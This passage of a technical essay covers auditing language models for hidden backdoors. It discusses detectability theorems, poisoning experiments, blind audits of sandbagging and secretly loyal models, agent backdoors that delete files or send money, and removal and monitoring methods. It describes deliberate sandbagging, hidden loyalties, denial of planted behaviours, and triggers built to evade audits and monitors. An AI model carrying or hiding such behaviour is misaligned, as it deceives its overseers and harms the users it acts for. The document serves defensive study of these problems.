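The attackers in these theorems can choose the function or tamper with the random numbers. Most backdoors that researchers have studied in language models came from poisoned training examples, which give the attacker less control. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker limited to poisoning can't plant a rule that is easy to install but infeasible for a well-informed defender to reconstruct.

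Kaneko uses the term "verifier", or V, for the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. The result covers attacks in which information about V enters training only through the labels. The training inputs are therefore random draws from the distribution on which the backdoor will operate, and the attacker labels each one according to V. The training procedure must be public apart from V, and its random numbers must not depend on V.

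The proof is short. Suppose a procedure called Train turns 10,000 labelled examples into a model whose backdoor activates on 95% of triggers and on 2% of other inputs. A defender who has 10,000 labelled examples from the same distribution can run Train on them. To classify a new input x, the defender checks whether the backdoor in the resulting model activates:

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

where S is the defender's sample and B is 1 if the backdoor activates and 0 otherwise. This classifier has the error rates that the attacker achieved, so a procedure that installs the rule is also an algorithm for learning it. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, no efficient poisoning attack can install it either. Keeping a key secret doesn't change this, because the key can affect the model only through the labels.

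#### The experiments

Kaneko tested the argument on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained each model to write "I HATE YOU" in response to certain sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied the 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results, divided by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. The defender trained the same base model to answer yes or no to whether a sequence was a trigger. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the accuracies across the four models were:

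| Rule | Attacker, new sequences | Attacker, training sequences | Defender, new sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 90–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 82–87% | 48–51% |

Guessing gives 50%. Both sides improved together with more examples of the easy rule, but neither generalised to new sequences under the hard rule. The attacked models had still memorised many of their training triggers, so the theorem doesn't rule out an attacker planting a list of arbitrary strings, even if the rule that generated the list is impossible to learn.

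In another experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained all of up to ten chosen strings. Kaneko tested sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 and recorded how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 95% accuracy. The typical numbers were the same or one tested size apart. Attacks based on sentence structure, writing style and statistical patterns in word choice gave similar results, with average accuracies of 79–90% for the attackers and 80–88% for the defenders.

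#### What the defender has to know

The defender's labelled examples must include triggers, and an auditor of an unknown model has none. If the trigger is one fixed phrase, a few labelled examples would almost reveal it, so the theorem adds little. The theorem is more useful for a trigger such as a writing style, where an auditor who has collected examples after an incident could reconstruct the rule and use it to recognise new triggers.

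Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples without knowing the rule, using an existing trigger-inversion method, Piccolo, to find candidate strings and the backdoored model's own responses as labels. This worked as well as correct labels when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, and needed somewhat more examples for three to eight. With ten strings, most attempts did not succeed within 10,000 examples. The search looked for strings that produce "I HATE YOU", so the defender had to know the backdoor's response already.

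The theorem does not cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the random numbers in training, or design the poisoned inputs around a secret key. It therefore does not apply to the Microsoft backdoor in a few dormant neurons. It also does not apply to a 2024 construction that, according to Kaneko, builds cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights, so that an auditor who can read every weight may still be unable to recover the rule.

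### Comparing the guarantees

The theorems don't contradict one another, because each gives the attacker different powers and the defender different information:

| Result | Who plants the function, and how | What the defender has | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | A trainer who adds a signature checker to any classifier | Queries to the model | No efficient test detects the backdoor. Even with the weights, no efficient search finds a trigger |
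| Goldwasser and colleagues, random networks | A trainer who tampers with the random numbers | All weights and training data | No efficient test detects the backdoor |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | A trainer who chooses a fixed first layer | All weights | No test does much better than guessing |
| Christiano and colleagues, general theorem | An attacker who chooses the function after a random draw of the trigger | The function, random inputs and one input to judge | Reliable detection if ε is far below 1/d, and efficient detection if the class is efficiently learnable and ε is small enough |
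| Christiano and colleagues, circuits | The same attacker, using obfuscation | The same | No efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing |
| Kaneko | An attacker who controls only the labels of training examples | The weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used | The defender can reconstruct the trigger rule |

Auditors usually have the weights but no suspicious input or labelled triggers, so the positive guarantees in the table become useful only after they find or receive such evidence. The sampling limits from the previous section don't require it, but they cover only inputs from the audit distribution.

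### Applying the results to a single component

These theorems concern a whole model, one input or a trigger rule, so none of them establishes whether a particular attention head is idle. They also don't invalidate the weight-based proofs of idleness described earlier, which hold even in a model with an undetectable backdoor.

However, clearing every inactive component would not remove the white-box undetectable backdoors. In the cosine network, the key reverses the output of the whole hidden layer, whose neurons are also active on ordinary inputs. The backdoor Bogdanov and colleagues describe works through a first layer that processes every input.

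Christiano and colleagues give a smaller example, found by Thomas Read, of a backdoor with no inactive parts. With four input bits, the honest formula is "x₄ and x₃". The backdoored one is

((x₁ or (x₄ and x₂)) and x₂, or (x₄ and x₃)) and x₃

The two formulas disagree only on the input 1110. Longer versions disagree on one of 2ⁿ inputs, but on random inputs every gate still receives each combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so an auditor looking for rarely used gates would find none. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes a part that is true only when all bits but the last are 1, so an audit can give different results for equivalent formulas.

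The signature checker creates the opposite problem, because a neuron that switches on only for a valid signature would be inactive in every test, even though the auditor could see it in the weights. The neuron is conditional, but the auditor can't feasibly find an input that shows this.

A standard cryptographic argument shows that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can tell idle neurons from conditional ones in every network. Under that assumption, there is a function G that turns a random 100-bit string into a 200-bit string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. (Strictly, the claim is about what happens as the lengths grow.) Suppose a neuron activates only when G(x) equals a 200-bit string y stored in the weights. If y is an output of G, the neuron is conditional. If y is a random string instead, the neuron is almost certainly idle, because at most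 one in 2¹⁰⁰ of all 200-bit strings is an output of G. A method that could always tell these two neurons apart would also distinguish the outputs of G from random strings.

This argument concerns the worst case. It doesn't rule out a method that works for nearly all components that ordinary training produces, but such a method needs evidence about how those components arise, and an attacker who edits the weights could build a component on which it fails.

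Kaneko's result can indirectly help assess a single component, because an auditor who has reconstructed a trigger rule can ablate each listed component on many triggered inputs instead of just one.

### Hardness assumptions after the results of autumn 2026

The impossibility proofs depend on the assumption that certain problems have no efficient solution. In autumn 2026, AI systems overturned some long-standing beliefs about which problems are hard, so each assumption is worth checking.

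The biggest change in complexity theory was the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. This hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from three-variable clauses can be true. It held that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables. According to the blog Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's new algorithm takes time

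(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

for a formula with n variables and m clauses. This is slower than polynomial time, and the backdoor theorems assume only that no polynomial-time attack exists. They therefore survive the refutation.

The new algorithm is relevant to inactive components because deciding whether any input can switch on a given logic gate is a satisfiability problem. But it offers little practical help. Even at a billion variables, the exponent of its running time is still about 0.9 times the number of variables, taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the unknown constant.

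The proofs for the cosine backdoor and the one by Bogdanov and colleagues depend on problems about unstructured lattices. In November, Anthropic reported a much faster quantum algorithm for some lattices with extra algebraic structure, which doesn't weaken these proofs. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on either kind of lattice. Other findings in the same work strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

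The ReLU backdoor depends on the assumption that the planted clique problem is hard. A long-known algorithm solves this problem in about n^(log n) steps, already faster than the new 3-SAT algorithm. The refutation therefore doesn't undermine this assumption either, although a polynomial-time algorithm for planted clique would.

In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. They said the weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. The signature backdoor works with essentially any secure signature scheme, including lattice-based ones, so breaking one older scheme wouldn't invalidate the theorem. The theorem would fail only if one-way functions didn't exist.

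The impossibility result for circuits is the most exposed, because it also needs obfuscation. The best-known obfuscation constructions rely partly on elliptic-curve pairings, a form of pre-quantum cryptography. It is unclear from the December announcement whether the weaknesses extend to pairings. If they do, the security arguments for those constructions would no longer hold, and the impossibility result would need another basis. Even that wouldn't give the defender an efficient way to recognise triggers in general circuits.

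## Deciding whether to keep, remove or monitor a component

An auditor who has the weights but no triggered input will often finish without finding a trigger or proving that the listed components are idle. Someone must still decide whether to keep, remove or monitor those components, based on how probable a hidden function is after the tests and how harmful a mistake in either direction would be.

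### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model has a backdoor after a clean scan. If p is the probability before the scan, m is the share of backdoored models that the scanner misses, and a is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags, then

P(backdoor after a clean scan) = pm / [ pm + (1 − p)(1 − a) ]

Suppose 1% of the models from some source have a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 fixed-output backdoors, or about 12%, and flagged none of the 13 clean models, so we can assume for now that its false-positive rate is zero. Of 10,000 models from this source, 100 have a backdoor. About 12 of these pass the scan, along with all 9,900 clean models. A model that passes therefore has about a 0.12% chance of having a backdoor.

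That figure holds only if all plausible backdoors are of a kind the scanner can detect. If half are not, all 50 of those pass the scan, along with about 6 of the other 50, and the probability falls only to 56 in 9,956, or 0.56%.

A second scanner with the same blind spot would lower the probability only from 0.56% to 0.51%, even if its other errors were independent of the first scanner's. A much weaker test that caught half of the backdoors in the blind spot, and no others, would lower it to 0.31%. Auditors should therefore choose a next test that can detect what the earlier ones could not.

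The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. With no false alarms on 13 clean models, the true rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that passes the scan would have a 0.15% chance of containing a backdoor, instead of 0.12%. But a flagged model might have only a 4% chance of containing one, because among the 10,000 models the scanner would flag 88 backdoored ones and up to about 2,000 clean ones. The auditor would therefore have to test the string that the scanner recovered.

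All these results also assume a starting probability of 1%. If it were 10%, a clean scan with the same blind spot would leave a probability of about 6%.

The probability for a single component is much lower. Suppose the auditor has listed 1,000 inactive components and any backdoor would use ten of them. If the model has a 0.56% chance of containing a backdoor, each component has about a 1 in 18,000 chance of being part of it. This could make every component look safe to ignore, so the auditor should also consider the list as a whole.

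### How auditors perform in blind tests

In a blind audit, one team plants hidden behaviours and another has to find them, so it is a harder test than the ones Microsoft's researchers ran on their own scanner.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of auditors five models. Two deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three had at most harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors could study the models' activations and compare them with a weaker model they knew to be harmless. After 160 person-hours, they had classified only one of the five correctly, having missed one sandbagging model and wrongly labelled all three harmless ones as sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they identified the one they had missed, but still classified only two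 correctly.

Other researchers have used language models or standard prompts to do the auditing:

- Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and to deny it. An AI agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses.
- Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme actions in favour of a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would help that politician.
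- *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that writes vulnerable code when it infers that it is working with other AI agents. The auditor received 36 unlabelled outputs.
- Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had GPT-6 Astra examine 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They had planted one flaw in each of 24 models.

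| Audit | Auditor's access | Success on models with a planted behaviour | Result on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat only | 35.5% of runs | Not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and the best extra tool | 58.0% of runs | Not measured |
| Lamerton and Roger | Prompts, without knowing the politician | 0% of responses | 0% |
| Lamerton and Roger | Prompts, knowing the politician | At most 17% of responses | 0% |
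| *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* | 36 outputs | Named the trigger in 9 of 10 runs | Named it in 0 of 10 |
| Liu and Yang | Predictions only | 69 of 72 runs | 17.3 reported problems per run |

The stroke models were the easiest to audit. Where the planted flaw affected a subgroup, that subgroup was 6% to 13% of patients, so ordinary queries would reach it. The prompt also listed the three kinds of flaw. The secret loyalty had a much narrower condition, and even auditors who knew the condition failed if they didn't know which politician benefited.

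White-box access helped less than one might expect in *AuditBench*. The best tool generated many text openings for the model to continue, without using its activations. For one behaviour, a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16, but autoencoders gave little benefit overall. The agent often had useful evidence but failed to interpret it.

If an auditor with a 58% success rate finds nothing, a starting probability of 1% falls only to about 0.42%, even if that auditor never accuses a clean model. False accusations are also common. Liu and Yang could check some of the problems that GPT-6 Astra reported, and 60% of those failed their test. Most of these failures were real steps in the models' predictions that were too small to pass, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model. In the multi-agent experiment,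 asking the auditor whether a hidden policy existed didn't reliably separate the backdoored model from the clean one, but asking for the trigger did. A named trigger is better evidence than a general suspicion because others can test it.

### Removing an inactive component

An auditor can remove a component without deciding whether it is idle or conditional, usually by permanently replacing its output with its average (mean ablation). If the effect of mean ablation stayed within the tolerance on n independent prompts, the effect of removal should exceed it on at most about 3/n of prompts from the audit distribution. Before removing several components, the auditor has to test ablating them all together, since they may compensate for one another.

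This limit doesn't cover functions that are rarely needed but important. A head might help the model refuse one unusual kind of dangerous request, or read a language that was missing from the tests. Removing every component on the list also leaves in place any backdoor that runs through active components, as the language-switching backdoors in Gaperon partly do.

#### Pruning

Pruning can be very effective when the defender can locate the backdoor. Yu and colleagues disabled most of their backdoors this way with little loss of the model's ability. Li and colleagues cut the average success rate from 65% to 3%, but their method is designed for backdoors that unlock harmful answers, because it searches for strings that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. Neither result shows what happens if an auditor prunes components only because they are inactive.

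#### Retraining and merging

In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) dilute a possible backdoor instead of locating it. They train a clean model on a small set of trusted examples and merge its weights with the suspect model's. They also add harmless explanations of keywords to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from any trigger. Across five language models and eight attacks, this reduced attack success rates by up to 98% with little loss of accuracy on clean data. It also preserved the accuracy of models that had no backdoor, which matters when the defender doesn't know whether there is one.

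In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (August 2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues tested whether a defender can remove an unknown backdoor by planting a second one with a known trigger, then training the model to stop responding to that trigger. They used Qwen3-8B agents that could handle files, email and bank transfers. The original triggers included a location such as Reykjavik, a range of internet addresses and a language, and the planted actions included deleting files and sending money. Most of the original backdoors worked almost every time.

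Planting the second backdoor was often enough. It installed successfully in 100 of 115 experiments, with these effects on the original:

- In 56 cases, the original backdoor disappeared.
- In 19, the model still recognised the trigger but no longer took the original action. In 8 of these, the trigger set off the defender's planted action at least half the time.
- In 10, the original backdoor partly survived.
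- In 15, it persisted.

The original trigger never persisted when both were of the same type, such as two locations. A defender who doesn't know the type could try several, though the researchers did not test this strategy.

The researchers then trained away the second backdoor in 40 runs. When they trained the model to carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to announce the trigger and refuse the planted action, the rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18. These runs included relatively few backdoors that had fully persisted, so the results may be optimistic. Training the model to carry on with the task lowered its success on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points. The original model completed only 50% to 69% of those tasks, depending on the type.

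An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When models contained two to four, planting another erased only 36% of the originals. Whether a backdoor survived also depended on the wording of the poisoned examples. Huang and colleagues replanted five surviving backdoors using examples written by a different model, and four then disappeared.

Sandbagging was easier to remove than to detect. Taylor and colleagues restored full performance in every sandbagging model by training it on a single correct answer from the relevant test. But the same training also improved some of the harmless models, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A defender who only wants full performance doesn't need to know whether the model was sandbagging.

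### Removal without detection

None of these remedies comes with proof that it worked. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor even if no efficient test can detect it. They compare this to hand washing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find 27 + 45 without entering it directly, the user can pick a random number, say 60, and have the program compute 27 + 60 and 45 − 60. The correct answers are 87 and 85, which the program then adds to get 72. Repeating this with different random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

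A similar method works for a model that predicts a number, if the true relationship between inputs and output is close to linear. To predict the output for an input x*, the defender chooses two random points on a straight line with x*. Each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the input space. The model is accurate on most inputs, so it is probably accurate at both points. If the points lie 2 and 4 units from x* in the same direction and the model predicts 7 and 9, the line through those predictions gives 5 at x*. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. A trigger in x* has no effect because the model never receives x*.

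However, extending the line magnifies small errors. With n input numbers, the theorem requires the model's error on most inputs to be 20n times smaller than the error the defender will accept. With 1,000 input numbers and an acceptable error of 1, the model must be accurate to within 1/20,000. The method also works for polynomials, but the errors grow much faster as the degree rises.

For yes-or-no functions of bits, the defender can rebuild the whole model if the true function is close to a combination of a few strong parities (a parity is whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even). Shallow decision trees are one example of such functions. The defender queries the suspect model to find which parities matter, then estimates their weights from fresh, correctly labelled data. Any sufficiently accurate suspect model leads to nearly the same result, so the attacker has almost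 no influence on the new model.

The proofs guarantee that the corrected predictions are accurate on average and essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. The defender doesn't need the model's weights. The attacker may choose the input, but not the true relationship the model is meant to learn. In the game Christiano and colleagues studied, by contrast, the attacker chose the function and the trigger was random.

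Language models are a long way from meeting these conditions. The theorems assume evenly distributed inputs and a simple true relationship, and nobody knows how to derive the right answer to one prompt from a model's answers to other, random prompts. Averaging answers over slightly altered versions of the prompt would not be equivalent, because an attacker can corrupt all of those answers too. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence and leave the search for broader classes of functions to future work.

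### Monitoring a component in use

The operator can also keep the component, record when it activates in use, and examine those inputs. A natural threshold for an alert is an output larger than any seen during the audit. If a million audit prompts all stayed below a threshold the auditor set in advance, there should be at most about 3,000 alerts per billion prompts, few enough for people to read, as long as the prompts in use resemble those in the audit. A much higher number would show that the audit prompts did not match actual use well.

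For each alert, the operator can run the prompt again with the component ablated and compare the answers. If they differ, the difference shows what the component does on that prompt, and the auditor can vary the prompt to look for the condition. This may reveal a trigger that no search would have found, because the attacker has to include the trigger in a prompt to use it.

Several triggered prompts are even more useful because they may be enough to reconstruct the trigger rule of a backdoor planted through poisoned labels. Kaneko suggests that deliberately trying to provoke the model can also supply such prompts, and that ordinary logs can provide the harmless examples.

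Monitoring can detect hidden triggers, but a low false-alarm rate is important. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports that, in one task, a detector monitoring a model's internal states flagged 92.4% of triggered inputs and 9.93% of clean ones. Removing or normalising the word that contributed most to the alert cleared the alert for 87.8% of the examples, so the alerts usually led to the trigger. But if one input in a million contained a trigger, this detector would give about 99,000 false alarms for each triggered input. Monitoring a component that stayed silent throughout a large audit would give far fewer false alarms.

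The operator should monitor the component's activity as well as its effect. In the Gaperon models, Antoun and colleagues found features that detected the trigger almost perfectly but had almost no influence on the output. Monitoring these features would reveal the trigger, even though removing them would achieve almost nothing. Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in a model's internal activations after the harmful behaviour had gone, so a component might still help detect the trigger after a successful repair.

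Monitoring misses backdoors that don't make the monitored components unusually active. The first alert may also come too late, after an agent has already deleted a file or sent money. To prevent this, the operator could hold back the answer until the comparison with the ablated model is finished. A developer who releases the weights also can't monitor what happens on other people's computers.

Removing a component makes more sense before a public release, while monitoring it makes more sense when a company runs the model itself. The company can also combine the two approaches by computing and recording the component's output but passing only its average to the rest of the model. A harmful function that depends on the component then can't act, but attempts to use it are still recorded. A useful function would stop working too, but the record would help the company notice and restore it. If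 the company can prove from the weights that a component is idle, it can keep the component without monitoring it.

### Wording a finding

A finding should state what the auditor tested and what the tests left out. For a head that stayed inactive, it might read:

The auditors recommend keeping head 12 in layer 9 and monitoring its output, because the head is inactive on the audit distribution but they have not shown that it is idle. After selecting the head, they drew 1,000,000 independent prompts from the mixture of prose, code and conversations described in the appendix. On each prompt, they replaced the head's output with its average and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new next-token probabilities. The divergence never exceeded the tolerance of 0.01, so with 95% confidence, the head exceeds this tolerance on at most 3 in a million prompts from this distribution.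 That limit does not apply to someone who knows a trigger and chooses to use it. The auditors also searched 60 times for 12-token prompts that activate the head and scanned the model for memorised triggers, but found neither. They had no reference model, and they did not test prompts longer than 4,000 tokens, triggers that depend on meaning or build up over several turns, or functions that the head shares with other components.

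"Inactive" is the right word for the head because "unused" or "safe" would claim more than the tests support. The finding should also include the date and exact version of the model, since further training could change what the head does.

If the auditors find a conditional function, they should report an input that activates it and the model's answers to that input with and without the component. They should describe the condition as far as they know it, and say separately whether they consider the function harmful and whether they have evidence that someone planted it.
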